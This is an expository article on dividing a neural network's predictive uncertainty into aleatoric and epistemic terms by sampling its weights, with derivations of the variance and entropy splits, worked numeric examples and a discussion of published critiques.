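# Splitting a neural network's predictive uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts by sampling its weights

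## Two reasons a prediction can be uncertain

A neural network trained in the ordinary way returns one answer for each input. Bayesian deep learning treats the network's weights as uncertain and returns a distribution of answers. Practitioners commonly split the width of that distribution into aleatoric uncertainty, which they attribute to randomness in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty, which they attribute to not knowing which model is right. They usually compute the split by running the network many times with different plausible weights and comparing the noise that each run predicts with the disagreement between runs.

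Both kinds of uncertainty arise when chemists predict how well an organic compound dissolves. They express solubility as log S, the base-10 logarithm of a concentration in moles per litre, so one unit is a factor of ten. Laboratories often disagree about the same compound. *Physics-Based Solubility Prediction for Organic Molecules* reports that when Avdeef and colleagues cleaned solubility data, the standard deviation between laboratories fell as low as 0.17 log units for 100 compounds whose records they could select, check and correct. For 32 compounds for which this did not work, it was 0.62, roughly a factor of four in concentration.

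Suppose a network predicts a log S of −3 for two compounds, with a standard deviation of 0.6 for each. The first compound resembles hundreds in the training data, whose published values scatter by about 0.6. The second has a structure that no training compound shares. Laboratories might agree closely on its solubility, but the network has had nothing to learn it from.

A chemist should treat the two predictions differently. For the first compound, more training data of the same quality would barely change the width, because new laboratories' values would scatter like the earlier ones. The chemist should either plan for the whole range or pay for a better-controlled measurement. For the second compound, measuring it or a few of its relatives and retraining the network could narrow the prediction a great deal, and until then the chemist should put little trust in the −3. *A Systematic Survey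 and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) lists the decisions at stake, which are whether to believe a promising result from a computer search through candidate compounds and which compounds to test next. A laboratory that ranked its candidates by total width alone would be as likely to spend its budget on the first compound as on the second.

Not every decision needs the distinction. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, and if they have to bet at once, it doesn't matter which bet they face. It does matter if they can check a dictionary first. Hüllermeier and Waegeman see the practical value of the split in similar situations, such as a classifier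 that may decline to answer, or active learning, where an algorithm picks the examples a person should label next.

### From one network to a distribution over networks

Write a network as a function $f(x; w)$ of an input $x$ and a long list of weights $w$, the numbers that training adjusts. With its weights fixed, the function gives the same output every time, so something has to connect that output to an outcome that scatters. The *likelihood*, $p(y \mid x, w)$, does this: it is the probability distribution over the outcome $y$ that a network with weights $w$ predicts for the input $x$. For a numeric outcome the usual choice is a normal distribution centred on the network's output. Its variance $\sigma^2$ is the *noise variance*, which may be one constant for all inputs or a second output of the network that changes from input to input. For an outcome that falls into one of $K$ classes,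 the network produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum:

$$p(y = c \mid x, w) = \frac{\exp f_c(x; w)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp f_k(x; w)}$$

A single network's predicted probabilities capture some uncertainty, but they don't measure how much its weights can be trusted. *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Gal, 2016) gives the example of a website that identifies a dog's breed from a photograph. If a visitor uploads a picture of a cat, the probabilities over breeds must still add up to one. The cat is an *out-of-distribution input*, meaning a kind of input that the training data did not contain. For an input far from the training data, a softmax can put nearly all of the probability on one class, as Gal illustrates with a sketch of a two-class problem.

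Many different settings of the weights may fit the dog photographs about equally well and still give different answers for the cat. The Bayesian approach keeps all of these settings and assigns each a degree of plausibility. It starts from a *prior*, $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights before any data arrive, often a standard normal distribution for each weight. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the training data $D$, which consist of inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$:

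$$p(w \mid X, Y) = \frac{p(Y \mid X, w)\, p(w)}{p(Y \mid X)}$$

The result is the *weight posterior*, the probability distribution over the network's weights after seeing the training data. A setting of the weights gets a high posterior probability if it was plausible to begin with and makes the observed outcomes likely. The denominator is the numerator integrated over every possible setting of the weights, and nobody can evaluate that integral exactly for a network of useful size. Practitioners therefore use an approximation, $q(w)$, that they can draw samples from. In practice, "the posterior" of a neural network always means such an approximation.

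To predict, one averages the likelihood over the weights, each setting counting in proportion to its plausibility. The outcome of this averaging is the *predictive distribution*:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, w_t), \qquad w_t \sim q(w)$$

Each $w_t$ is a *weight sample* (or draw), a complete set of network weights taken from the approximate posterior, and $T$ is the number of draws. The sum averages the predicted distributions rather than the point predictions. If half of the draws predict a log S close to −2 for a compound and the other half predict one close to −4, each with little noise, the predictive distribution has two peaks and almost no probability at −3, even though −3 is its mean.

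The approximation has two sources of error. One is the use of a finite number of draws in place of an integral, and this error shrinks as $T$ grows. The other is the use of $q(w)$ in place of the true posterior, and no number of draws will remove the error this causes.

A few numbers can summarize the predictive distribution. Its mean, the *predictive mean*, is the average of the weight samples' predictions. The *variance* is the average squared distance of the outcome from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the outcome. Classes have no distances between them, so the usual measure for classification is the *entropy*, $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is in nats when the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest, at $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. A fair coin has an entropy of about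 0.69 nats.

These two measures of spread, variance and entropy, each follow from a particular penalty for being wrong, a result from decision theory that Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) restate in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. If a forecaster must name a single number and the penalty is the squared error, the best choice is the mean, and the expected penalty is the variance. If the forecaster must state a full distribution and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the best choice is the distribution they believe, and the expected penalty is the entropy. Both expectations are calculated under the forecaster's own beliefs, so a narrow distribution in the wrong place still has low variance and low entropy.

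### The two concepts and the two terms

Aleatoric uncertainty is attributed to randomness in the outcome, and it would remain even for someone who knew the right model. Epistemic uncertainty is attributed to not knowing which model is right. Gal traces "aleatoric" to the Latin *aleator*, a dice player, and "epistemic" to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow a weather-forecasting example from Kull and Flach. A forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, which is roughly the aleatoric case. A forecaster can also have a best estimate of 20% but be quite unsure of it for lack of data, which is closer to the epistemic case.

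The formulas split the *total uncertainty*, which is the variance or entropy of the predictive distribution, into two terms. The *aleatoric term* is the average of the noise that each weight sample predicts. The *epistemic term* measures how much the samples' predictions differ from one another. Much of the literature uses "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for both the concepts and these computed terms, but the arithmetic does not guarantee that the two coincide.

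The aleatoric term is an average of noise levels predicted by networks that may all be wrong about the noise. A network that has seen few compounds of some class has little evidence of how much laboratories disagree about that class, and averaging many such networks' guesses does not supply the missing evidence. Bickford Smith and colleagues make the same point about entropy. With a finite training set, the average entropy of the sampled networks' predictions only estimates the entropy that would remain after training on unlimited data, and the estimate can be far off.

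The epistemic term can also leave out part of the epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish the gap between the trained model and the best model of its type from the gap between that best model and the best possible predictor of any type. They count ignorance about either gap as epistemic. Weight samples from a single network design can reflect only the first. Under *misspecification*, where no setting of the weights reproduces the process that generated the data, the samples may all agree closely on a wrong answer, leaving the epistemic term close to zero.

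Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatoric also depends on the model's inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap on one measured feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. Solubility prediction is a realistic example. *Data-driven organic solubility prediction at the limit of aleatoric uncertainty* describes experimental error in the field as typically systematic rather than random, and the known sources of disagreement include acidity, temperature and sample purity. A network given only the molecule's structure has to treat the resulting scatter as noise, but one also given the laboratory conditions could explain some of that scatter. This is why Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the entropy split "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data". Many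 authors define epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind, a definition that *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects in its title.

### Where the split comes from

Engineers debated these labels before deep learning researchers adopted them. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) discussed them for structural risk analysis and tied them to the modeller's judgement. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. They justified the labels on pragmatic grounds, because the labels make clear which uncertainties could be reduced. They also warned that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another.

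*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) explains that wind loads are uncertain both because wind is random and because engineers know its long-term statistics only through historical records. If the records understate the wind, they do so for every building whose designers relied on them, and failures that seemed independent in the calculations become likely to occur together. The paper also gives the example of a structure whose strength has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and whose load has mean 20 and standard deviation 4. The load exceeds the strength with a probability of about 0.27%, but if those means and standard deviations are themselves uncertain, the failure probability varies with them. Similarly, sampling a network's weights gives a set of candidate models, each with some randomness in its predictions, and there is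 also uncertainty about which candidate is right.

Bayesian neural networks go back to the late 1980s and early 1990s, and Bickford Smith and colleagues find the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in use in machine learning by 2012. They credit the terms' popularity to Gal's thesis and the papers that followed. The thesis offered a way to sample weights that takes little computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units of a network at each step, and Gal argued that leaving it on at prediction time amounts to sampling weights from an approximate posterior. Anyone with a network trained with dropout could then run it $T$ times on one input and compute the mean and spread of the outputs, a procedure called *Monte Carlo dropout*.

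Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, gave the network a second output for the noise variance, so that the predicted noise could vary across an image. They expected distance estimates, for example, to be far noisier for a photograph of a featureless wall than for one of a richly textured scene. They then added the average predicted noise to the spread of predictions across dropout runs.

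*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) gives both standard formulas. The variance formula uses the law of total variance, by which the total is the average noise variance plus the variance of the mean predictions across draws of the weights. The entropy formula subtracts the average entropy of the individual draws' predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction. The difference is the *mutual information* between the outcome and the weights, which is how much one should expect to learn about the weights by observing the outcome. Researchers in active learning already used that quantity to choose which examples to label, which helps explain why the entropy version became the usual one for classification.

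### The calculation in order

Gillis and Trappenberg separate the method that produces a set of predictions from the measure that summarises them. They note that any method that produces samples can be used with any measure computed from samples. The first three steps below make up the method.

1. Choose a network and a likelihood, and train it so as to obtain an approximate weight posterior. A common alternative is a *deep ensemble*: several networks trained separately from different random starting weights, which then serve as the weight samples.
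2. Draw $T$ sets of weights.
3. Run the input through the network once with each set. Every run returns a distribution over the outcome, in the form of a mean and a noise variance or a list of class probabilities.
4. Average the $T$ distributions to get the predictive distribution and its mean.
5. Average the noise variances, or the entropies, of the $T$ runs to get the aleatoric term.
6. Compute the variance of the $T$ means, or subtract the average entropy from the entropy of the averaged prediction, to get the epistemic term.
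7. If the task has several outputs, or calls for one figure covering many inputs, combine the terms across them.

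## Mean and spread for a single numeric output

When a network predicts a single number, the split can be computed from a few averages. Suppose a network estimates the distance in metres from a camera to a surface, one of the tasks on which Kendall and Gal tried their method. For each draw $t$ of the weights, the network returns a mean $\mu_t$, which is the estimated distance, and a noise variance $\sigma_t^2$ in square metres. The aleatoric term is the average of the $\sigma_t^2$. The epistemic term is the average squared difference between the $\mu_t$ and the predictive mean, which is the average of the $\mu_t$.

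For one point in one image, four draws might give these numbers:

| Draw | Mean | Noise variance | Squared difference from 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Average | 2.2 | 0.315 | 0.20 |

The predictive mean is 2.2 metres. The aleatoric term is 0.315, the epistemic term is 0.20 (or 0.27 if one divides by $T-1$ instead of $T$), and the total variance is 0.515.

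### Why the two terms add up

The sum is correct because of the law of total variance. When values fall into groups, their total variance equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the group means. Here, each group is the distribution of outcomes that one weight sample predicts.

Sampling from the predictive distribution means picking one of the four networks at random, then drawing a distance from the normal distribution that network predicts. The result can be far from 2.2 because the chosen network has an unusual mean, or because the drawn distance is far from that network's mean. The epistemic term measures the first effect and the aleatoric term measures the second.

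The proof uses only the fact that a variance equals the average of the square minus the square of the average. Write $\mu(w)$ and $\sigma^2(w)$ for the mean and noise variance that a network with weights $w$ predicts. With the weights fixed, rearranging that fact gives

$$\mathbb{E}[y^2 \mid x, w] = \sigma^2(w) + \mu(w)^2$$

Averaging over the weights gives $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_w[\mu(w)]$ for the outcome and $\mathbb{E}[y^2 \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_w[\sigma^2(w)] + \mathbb{E}_w[\mu(w)^2]$ for its square. Subtracting the square of the first from the second leaves

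$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_w[\sigma^2(w)] + \mathbb{E}_w[\mu(w)^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}_w[\mu(w)]\big)^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w[\sigma^2(w)]}_{\text{aleatoric term}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w[\mu(w)]}_{\text{epistemic term}}$$

In *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics*, Basora, Viens and colleagues (2023) apply this method to networks that predict how many more flights an aircraft engine can make before it fails. The method requires only that the variances be finite, so the distributions need not be normal.

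Replacing each average over the weights with an average over $T$ draws gives the formula that Kendall and Gal use for the total:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x] \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2$$

The first two pieces together are the epistemic term, which in the example is 5.04 − 4.84 = 0.20, as in the table. The equation is exact for the lottery with exactly $T$ networks. The approximation sign is needed when $T$ draws approximate the whole posterior. In code, averaging the squared differences directly is safer, because subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers loses digits and can make a small spread around a large mean come out as zero or even negative.

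If the noise variance is the same for all inputs, the aleatoric term is that constant. Haq (2026) chose this setting for the experiments in *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* so that any change in the width of the prediction from one input to another had to come from the epistemic term.

The identity also holds regardless of where the candidate distributions come from. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to networks pretrained on many data tables. The paper uses it to evaluate rules for deciding which measurements to take before predicting an outcome.

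### Standard deviations and missing terms

Variances in square metres are hard to interpret, so Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking square roots, which gives standard deviations in metres. In the example, the epistemic term becomes 0.447 metres, the aleatoric term 0.561 and the total 0.718. The first two add up to 1.008, more than the total, because the total standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squares. Basora and colleagues plot standard deviations for their engines and point out that the epistemic and aleatoric curves do not sum to the total curve.

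Taking square roots also changes each term's share of the total. The epistemic term is 39% of the total variance, but its square root is 62% of the total standard deviation. Anyone who describes a prediction as "mostly aleatoric" should therefore calculate the shares from the variances.

Averaging only the networks' own variances underestimates the total, because it leaves out the disagreement between the four networks' means. The average is 0.315, which gives a 95% interval of 2.2 ± 1.10 metres, but a draw from the lottery falls inside that interval only about 88% of the time. The error is largest where the networks disagree most. A single network with a noise output has only one set of weights, so there are no differences between means to measure, and Basora and colleagues therefore do not split the uncertainty of such networks.

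The opposite mistake is to leave out the noise. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, describe a common shortcut, which is to train several networks to output only point predictions and use the variance of those predictions as the uncertainty. In the example, this would keep the 0.20 and omit the 0.315. They compared the shortcut with networks that also learn a noise variance, using 20 training points from $y = x^3$ with normal noise of standard deviation 3. The networks that learned the noise variance gave better uncertainty estimates.

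### Replacing the mixture with one bell curve

With $T$ draws and normal noise, the predictive distribution is a *mixture*, the average of $T$ bell curves, so its mean and variance do not determine its shape. A 95% interval requires the points that cut off the outer 2.5% on each side, and a mixture has no simple formula for them. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore replace the mixture with a single normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) does the same with an ensemble of five networks.

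For the four draws in the table, the replacement works fairly well. Its 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 3.61 metres, and the mixture also puts about 95% of its probability there. But the mixture puts 3.7% above the interval and only 0.9% below it, because the network with the largest mean also predicts the most noise. Even in this mild case, the replacement would mislead someone who mainly worries about underestimating the distance.

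A single normal distribution approximates the mixture less well when the draws form two clusters. Suppose the camera faces a glass door. Two draws put the surface at 1.5 metres, where the glass is, and two put it at 2.9 metres, where the wall behind it is. Each has a noise variance of 0.025. The predictive mean is again 2.2 metres and the total variance is 0.49 + 0.025 = 0.515, so the single normal distribution is the same as before. It gives a probability of 32% to distances between 1.9 and 2.5 metres. The mixture gives that range only 0.6%, because none of the four networks predicts a distance near 2.2 metres.

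Entropy, unlike variance, distinguishes the two-cluster mixture, at about 0.27 nats, from the normal distribution of the same variance, at 1.09. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) notes that variance and entropy can rank two distributions in opposite orders when the distributions have several peaks. A distribution with nearly all its probability around two distant values can have the larger variance and the smaller entropy. Neither measure is better for every purpose. If the wall were at 29 metres instead of 2.9, confusing the glass with the wall would be a much larger error, and the variance would reflect this while the entropy would stay almost unchanged.

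Keeping the $T$ pairs of numbers is an easy way to avoid the problem. To get a 95% interval, one can pick a pair at random, draw a value from the distribution it describes, and repeat this many thousands of times, then sort the values and cut off 2.5% at each end. This takes no further runs of the network. If the clusters are far apart, a histogram of the values is more useful than any interval around the mean.

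### When the draws disagree about the noise

The epistemic term depends only on the means. Suppose two draws both predict a surface distance of 2.2 metres, but one predicts a noise variance of 0.1 and the other 0.9. The means don't vary, so the epistemic term is zero and the aleatoric term is the full 0.5. But the typical error could be about 0.3 metres or nearly a metre, depending on the draw. Ten repeated measurements of the same distance would usually show which is closer, so this is the kind of uncertainty the epistemic term is meant to capture.

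Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2025), in *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression*, turn this into a formal objection. They propose requirements for uncertainty measures and check which ones the standard formulas meet. One requirement is that epistemic uncertainty should be zero only when all candidate distributions are identical. Another, in its strict form, is that it should grow whenever the candidates spread further apart in any parameter while their average stays the same. The variance formula fails both. In one of their examples, all the candidates have the same mean, and their noise variances are spread evenly over a range. Widening the range leaves the variance-based epistemic term at zero, while the entropy-based term rises from 0.0004 to 0.0770.

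For the two draws with noise variances of 0.1 and 0.9, the mutual information is about 0.19 nats, so the entropy version detects the disagreement. However, the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, as it is for a normal distribution with a variance below about 0.059. Each network in the glass-door example has an entropy of about −0.43 nats, which would make the aleatoric term negative. Changing the units from metres to centimetres would also add 4.6 nats to that term, even though the surface and the camera would be the same. Bülte and colleagues conclude that the variance version meets more of their requirements and is easier to interpret.

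They also object that raising all the candidate noise variances by the same amount lowers the entropy-based epistemic term, from 0.0226 to 0.0010 in their example. This objection is weaker because noise variances of 10.1 and 10.9 are much harder to distinguish using data than 0.1 and 0.9, even though both pairs differ by 0.8. If the term is meant to measure how much the next outcome would reveal about the weights, it should fall.

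Penalising forecast errors differently gives different measures of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules*, Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) show that squared error gives the variance split, and they derive the corresponding terms for several other penalties. One version compares every draw with every other draw instead of with the average. With a logarithmic penalty, its epistemic term is 0.89 for the two draws that disagree about the noise. With squared error, the term is still zero for those two draws, and it is 0.40 for the four draws in the table, exactly twice the usual epistemic term. Two papers can therefore report different epistemic numbers for identical predictions, so a reader has to check the formulas before comparing them.

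More recent proposals have only partly solved this problem. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) builds its measures from the smallest regions that hold a given share of the probability. These measures meet a similar list of requirements, but they meet the one about spread only in its weak form, in which greater disagreement cannot lower the epistemic measure but may leave it unchanged. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2026) offers a family of measures in which the user chooses a function, the kernel, that controls properties such as sensitivity to the tails.

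How much the gap matters depends on how the numbers are used. Kelen, Jung and Benczur find in *Quantification vs. Reduction* that uncertainty about the variance has almost no effect on the negative log-likelihood, the score researchers usually use to judge such predictions. They explain that if the estimate of the variance is right on average, uncertainty about it changes only the shape of the predictive distribution. For the two draws, replacing their mixture with a single normal distribution of variance 0.5 worsens the expected score by only about 0.07 nats, even though one noise variance is nine times the other.

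The single normal distribution matches the mixture less well in the tails. The mixture gives a probability of about 1.3% to an outcome more than 2.12 metres from the mean, nearly five times what the normal distribution gives. An active-learning program that picks inputs by the variance-based epistemic term would also rank this input last, although measuring it would considerably reduce the model's uncertainty about the noise. When a decision depends on rare large errors or concerns where to collect data, the spread of the $\sigma_t^2$ is worth reporting alongside the two standard terms.

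Fixing the noise variance at one constant, as Haq did, removes this disagreement from the calculation, but the right constant is still unknown.

### Noise that is not normal

In all of these examples, each individual network predicts a normal distribution. Depeweg and colleagues drop that restriction by giving the network an extra random input $z$:

$$y = f(x, z; w) + \epsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \gamma), \quad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

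The extra input $z$ stands for influences on the outcome that the data do not record. Although $z$ follows a normal distribution, the network can reshape it. For example, if the network sends positive values of $z$ to one outcome and negative values to another, the noise has two peaks. For a new input, $z$ has to come from its original distribution, because only the outcome, which is still unknown, could give evidence about its value.

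A single run no longer gives the noise variance, so the calculation needs a second loop. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, draw one set of weights, hold it fixed and run the network with 200 different values of $z$. The mean and variance of those 200 outputs serve as $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$. They repeat this for 200 sets of weights, for a total of 40,000 runs per input, and then apply the law of total variance as before. They leave out $\epsilon$, whose variance would add to the aleatoric term.

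The loops must be nested to separate the epistemic and aleatoric terms. Drawing new weights and a new $z$ for every run would produce samples from the same predictive distribution, but would not show how much of their spread came from the weights. The inner loop also has to be long enough, because the random error in each inner mean inflates the epistemic term by the aleatoric term divided by the number of $z$ values.

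Depeweg and colleagues test the model on data in which the outcome follows $10\sin x$ or $10\cos x$ with equal probability, plus noise of variance 1. At $x = 0$, outcomes cluster around 0 and 10. A network that had learned this distribution perfectly would predict a mean of 5 and a noise variance of 26, of which 25 comes from the choice between the curves. All of that variance is aleatoric, whereas the two similar-looking peaks in the glass-door example came almost entirely from differences between networks' predictions.

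They generated 750 training points, most of them at the left end of the range, and split the uncertainty using entropy. The aleatoric term was lowest near $x = 0.75$, close to where the two curves cross and the two peaks merge into one. The epistemic term rose towards the right, where the data were sparse.

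## The split when the output is a class

A classifier needs no separate output for the noise, unlike a network that predicts a distance. If a network gives a patch of seafloor a probability of 0.9 of being reef, it also predicts that about one such patch in ten will be something else. If the outcome is 1 for reef and 0 for anything else, its mean is the probability $p$. Because 0 and 1 equal their own squares, its variance is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. This variance is 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9 and has a maximum of 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5.

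In *Towards Adaptive Benthic Habitat Mapping*, Shields, Pizarro and Williams (2020) trained a Bayesian neural network to classify seabed habitats, such as sand, reef and kelp, from sonar depth maps. The labels came from photographs taken by an underwater vehicle. Each sonar patch was 42 metres square, while a photograph covered about 1.5 by 1.2 metres. A patch could therefore contain several habitats, and even the right model would have to divide its probability among them.

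Suppose there are only two habitats, reef and sand, and two draws of the weights. For patch A, one draw gives reef a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. For patch B, both draws give reef a probability of 0.5. The averaged probability is 0.5 for both patches, so we can't distinguish them from the predictive distribution alone. But patch B looks like a border between reef and sand, whereas for patch A each draw fairly strongly favors a different habitat.

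### The entropy split

Write $p_{tc}$ for the probability that draw $t$ gives to class $c$, and $\bar p_c$ for its average over the $T$ draws. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from one distribution to another is the expected extra logarithmic penalty for forecasting with the second when outcomes follow the first. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The average divergence from the draws to their mean is

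$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{c} p_{tc}\log\frac{p_{tc}}{\bar p_c}$$

Separating the logarithm into $\log p_{tc} - \log \bar p_c$ gives two sums. The first is minus the average entropy of the draws. In the second, averaging $p_{tc}$ over the draws gives $\bar p_c$, which leaves the entropy of the averaged probabilities. Rearranged, this is the entropy split:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)}_{\text{aleatoric term}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic term}}$$

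The quantity $I$ is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights. It is zero only when every draw of the weights gives the same class probabilities.

### The variance split

The law of total variance works for classes as it did for distances, with $p_{tc}$ as the mean and $p_{tc}(1-p_{tc})$ as the noise variance:

$$\bar p_c(1-\bar p_c) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{tc}(1-p_{tc}) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (p_{tc}-\bar p_c)^2$$

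For the two patches, the two splits give the following numbers:

| | Patch A (0.9 and 0.1) | Patch B (0.5 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Mutual information | 0.368 | 0 |
| Total entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average noise variance | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the probabilities | 0.16 | 0 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both splits attribute all the uncertainty about patch B to noise. For patch A, the epistemic share is 53% of the entropy but 64% of the variance.

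With more than two classes, each class has its own variance. Shields and colleagues use a formula from Kwon and colleagues that arranges these variances in a matrix, treating $p_t$ as a column of probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big[\mathrm{diag}(p_t) - p_t p_t^{\top}\big] + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (p_t-\bar p)(p_t-\bar p)^{\top}$$

The diagonal of each matrix holds the variances of the individual classes, and the other entries hold the covariances. If the second matrix has a strongly negative entry for reef and kelp, draws that give reef a higher probability tend to give kelp a lower one. In the seafloor maps, the aleatoric term was higher where reef met sand. The epistemic term was higher on reef outcrops, particularly north-facing ones, which had few examples in the training data.

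Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, add up the variances of all the classes. With two classes, this doubles the total and both of its parts, so the shares stay the same. Patch A then has a total of 0.50, made up of 0.18 and 0.32.

### The penalty determines the measure

Variance corresponds to squared error and entropy to the logarithmic penalty, so neither 53% nor 64% is the correct share. Sale and colleagues extend this link to all three terms. The total is the lowest expected penalty a forecaster can achieve knowing only the draws. The aleatoric term is the expected penalty if the forecaster first learns which draw is right. The epistemic term is the difference, which is how much the forecaster expects that knowledge to reduce the penalty.

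Under squared error, the best forecast for patch A is 0.5, which gives a penalty of 0.25 whether the patch turns out to be reef or sand. A forecaster who knew which draw was right would forecast 0.9 or 0.1 and expect a penalty of 0.09. Knowing the right draw therefore reduces the expected penalty by 0.16. Under the logarithmic penalty, the corresponding values are 0.693, 0.325 and 0.368.

Suppose instead that a surveyor must name one habitat, and the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. For patch A the expected penalty is 0.5. It would fall to 0.1 if the surveyor knew which draw was right, so 80% of it is epistemic. If the draws gave reef probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the surveyor would name reef whichever draw was right, so the epistemic term for this decision would be zero even though the mutual information is 0.063.

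Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the decision and its losses determine which measure to use, so the choice need not be arbitrary. Two people who use the same network for different decisions may need different measures. They also concede that the right loss can be hard to specify. Someone making a habitat map, for example, may not know what its users will do with it, and in that case reporting both splits is more informative than picking one.

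### Objections to mutual information

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue that mutual information is flawed as a measure of epistemic uncertainty because it lacks several properties they would expect of such a measure.

One of these properties is that the term should be largest under complete ignorance. For two classes, Wimmer and colleagues represent complete ignorance by a uniform distribution, in which every probability of reef from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The average entropy is then 0.5 nats, which leaves a mutual information of only 0.193, or 28% of the total. Patch A's mutual information is almost twice as large. The maximum, 0.693, occurs when half of the draws give reef a probability of 1 and the other half give it a probability of 0. This is not complete ignorance, because someone in that position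 knows that the answer is clear-cut. Wimmer and colleagues therefore describe mutual information as a measure of conflict between hypotheses.

These numbers are reasonable if the epistemic term measures how much learning the right draw would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty. When the draws give probabilities of 0 and 1, learning the right one removes all the uncertainty, but under the uniform distribution it leaves half a nat on average. Sale and colleagues, including Wimmer, later acknowledged that this requirement is controversial.

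A deeper difficulty is that the uniform distribution could describe either a person who knows nothing about the patch or one who knows from long experience that all probabilities of reef are equally common. Wimmer and colleagues point out that a probability distribution does not distinguish these states, so any formula computed from it must give both the same value. They also show that the requirement conflicts with adding the terms. If the total and the epistemic term both start at the same maximum, the aleatoric term has to start at zero, even when the outcome is noisy.

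They also object that mutual information changes when all the probabilities shift by the same amount. In their example, a uniform distribution moves from the range 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.85, and they report that mutual information rises from 0.04 to 0.08 bits. Direct calculation gives a much smaller rise, from 0.039 to 0.043 bits. The effect is larger when the probabilities are closer to 0 or 1. Moving two draws from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.75 and 0.95 raises the mutual information from 0.020 to 0.042 nats, while the variance of the probabilities stays at 0.01. Whether this is a fault depends on the penalty, because the logarithmic penalty penalizes a given error in probability more heavily near 0 or 1.

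Mutual information always rises when the draws spread further apart around the same mean, contrary to the claim that it can fall. Spreading the draws leaves the entropy of their average unchanged but lowers their average entropy, because the entropy curve bends downwards everywhere, so the difference between the two grows. For two draws, the mutual information is zero when both are at 0.5, 0.368 when they are at 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.693 when they are at 1 and 0. Wimmer and colleagues offer a counterexample that goes from two draws at 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform distribution. It does not test the property, because the mean changes from 0.7 to 0.5, and the mutual information rises anyway, from 0.168 to 0.193.

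Toure and Stephens (2026) nevertheless repeat the claim in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, as do Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*. It contradicts a theorem by Sale and colleagues, who prove that an entropy measure summed class by class always grows under such a spread. With two classes, that measure is twice the mutual information.

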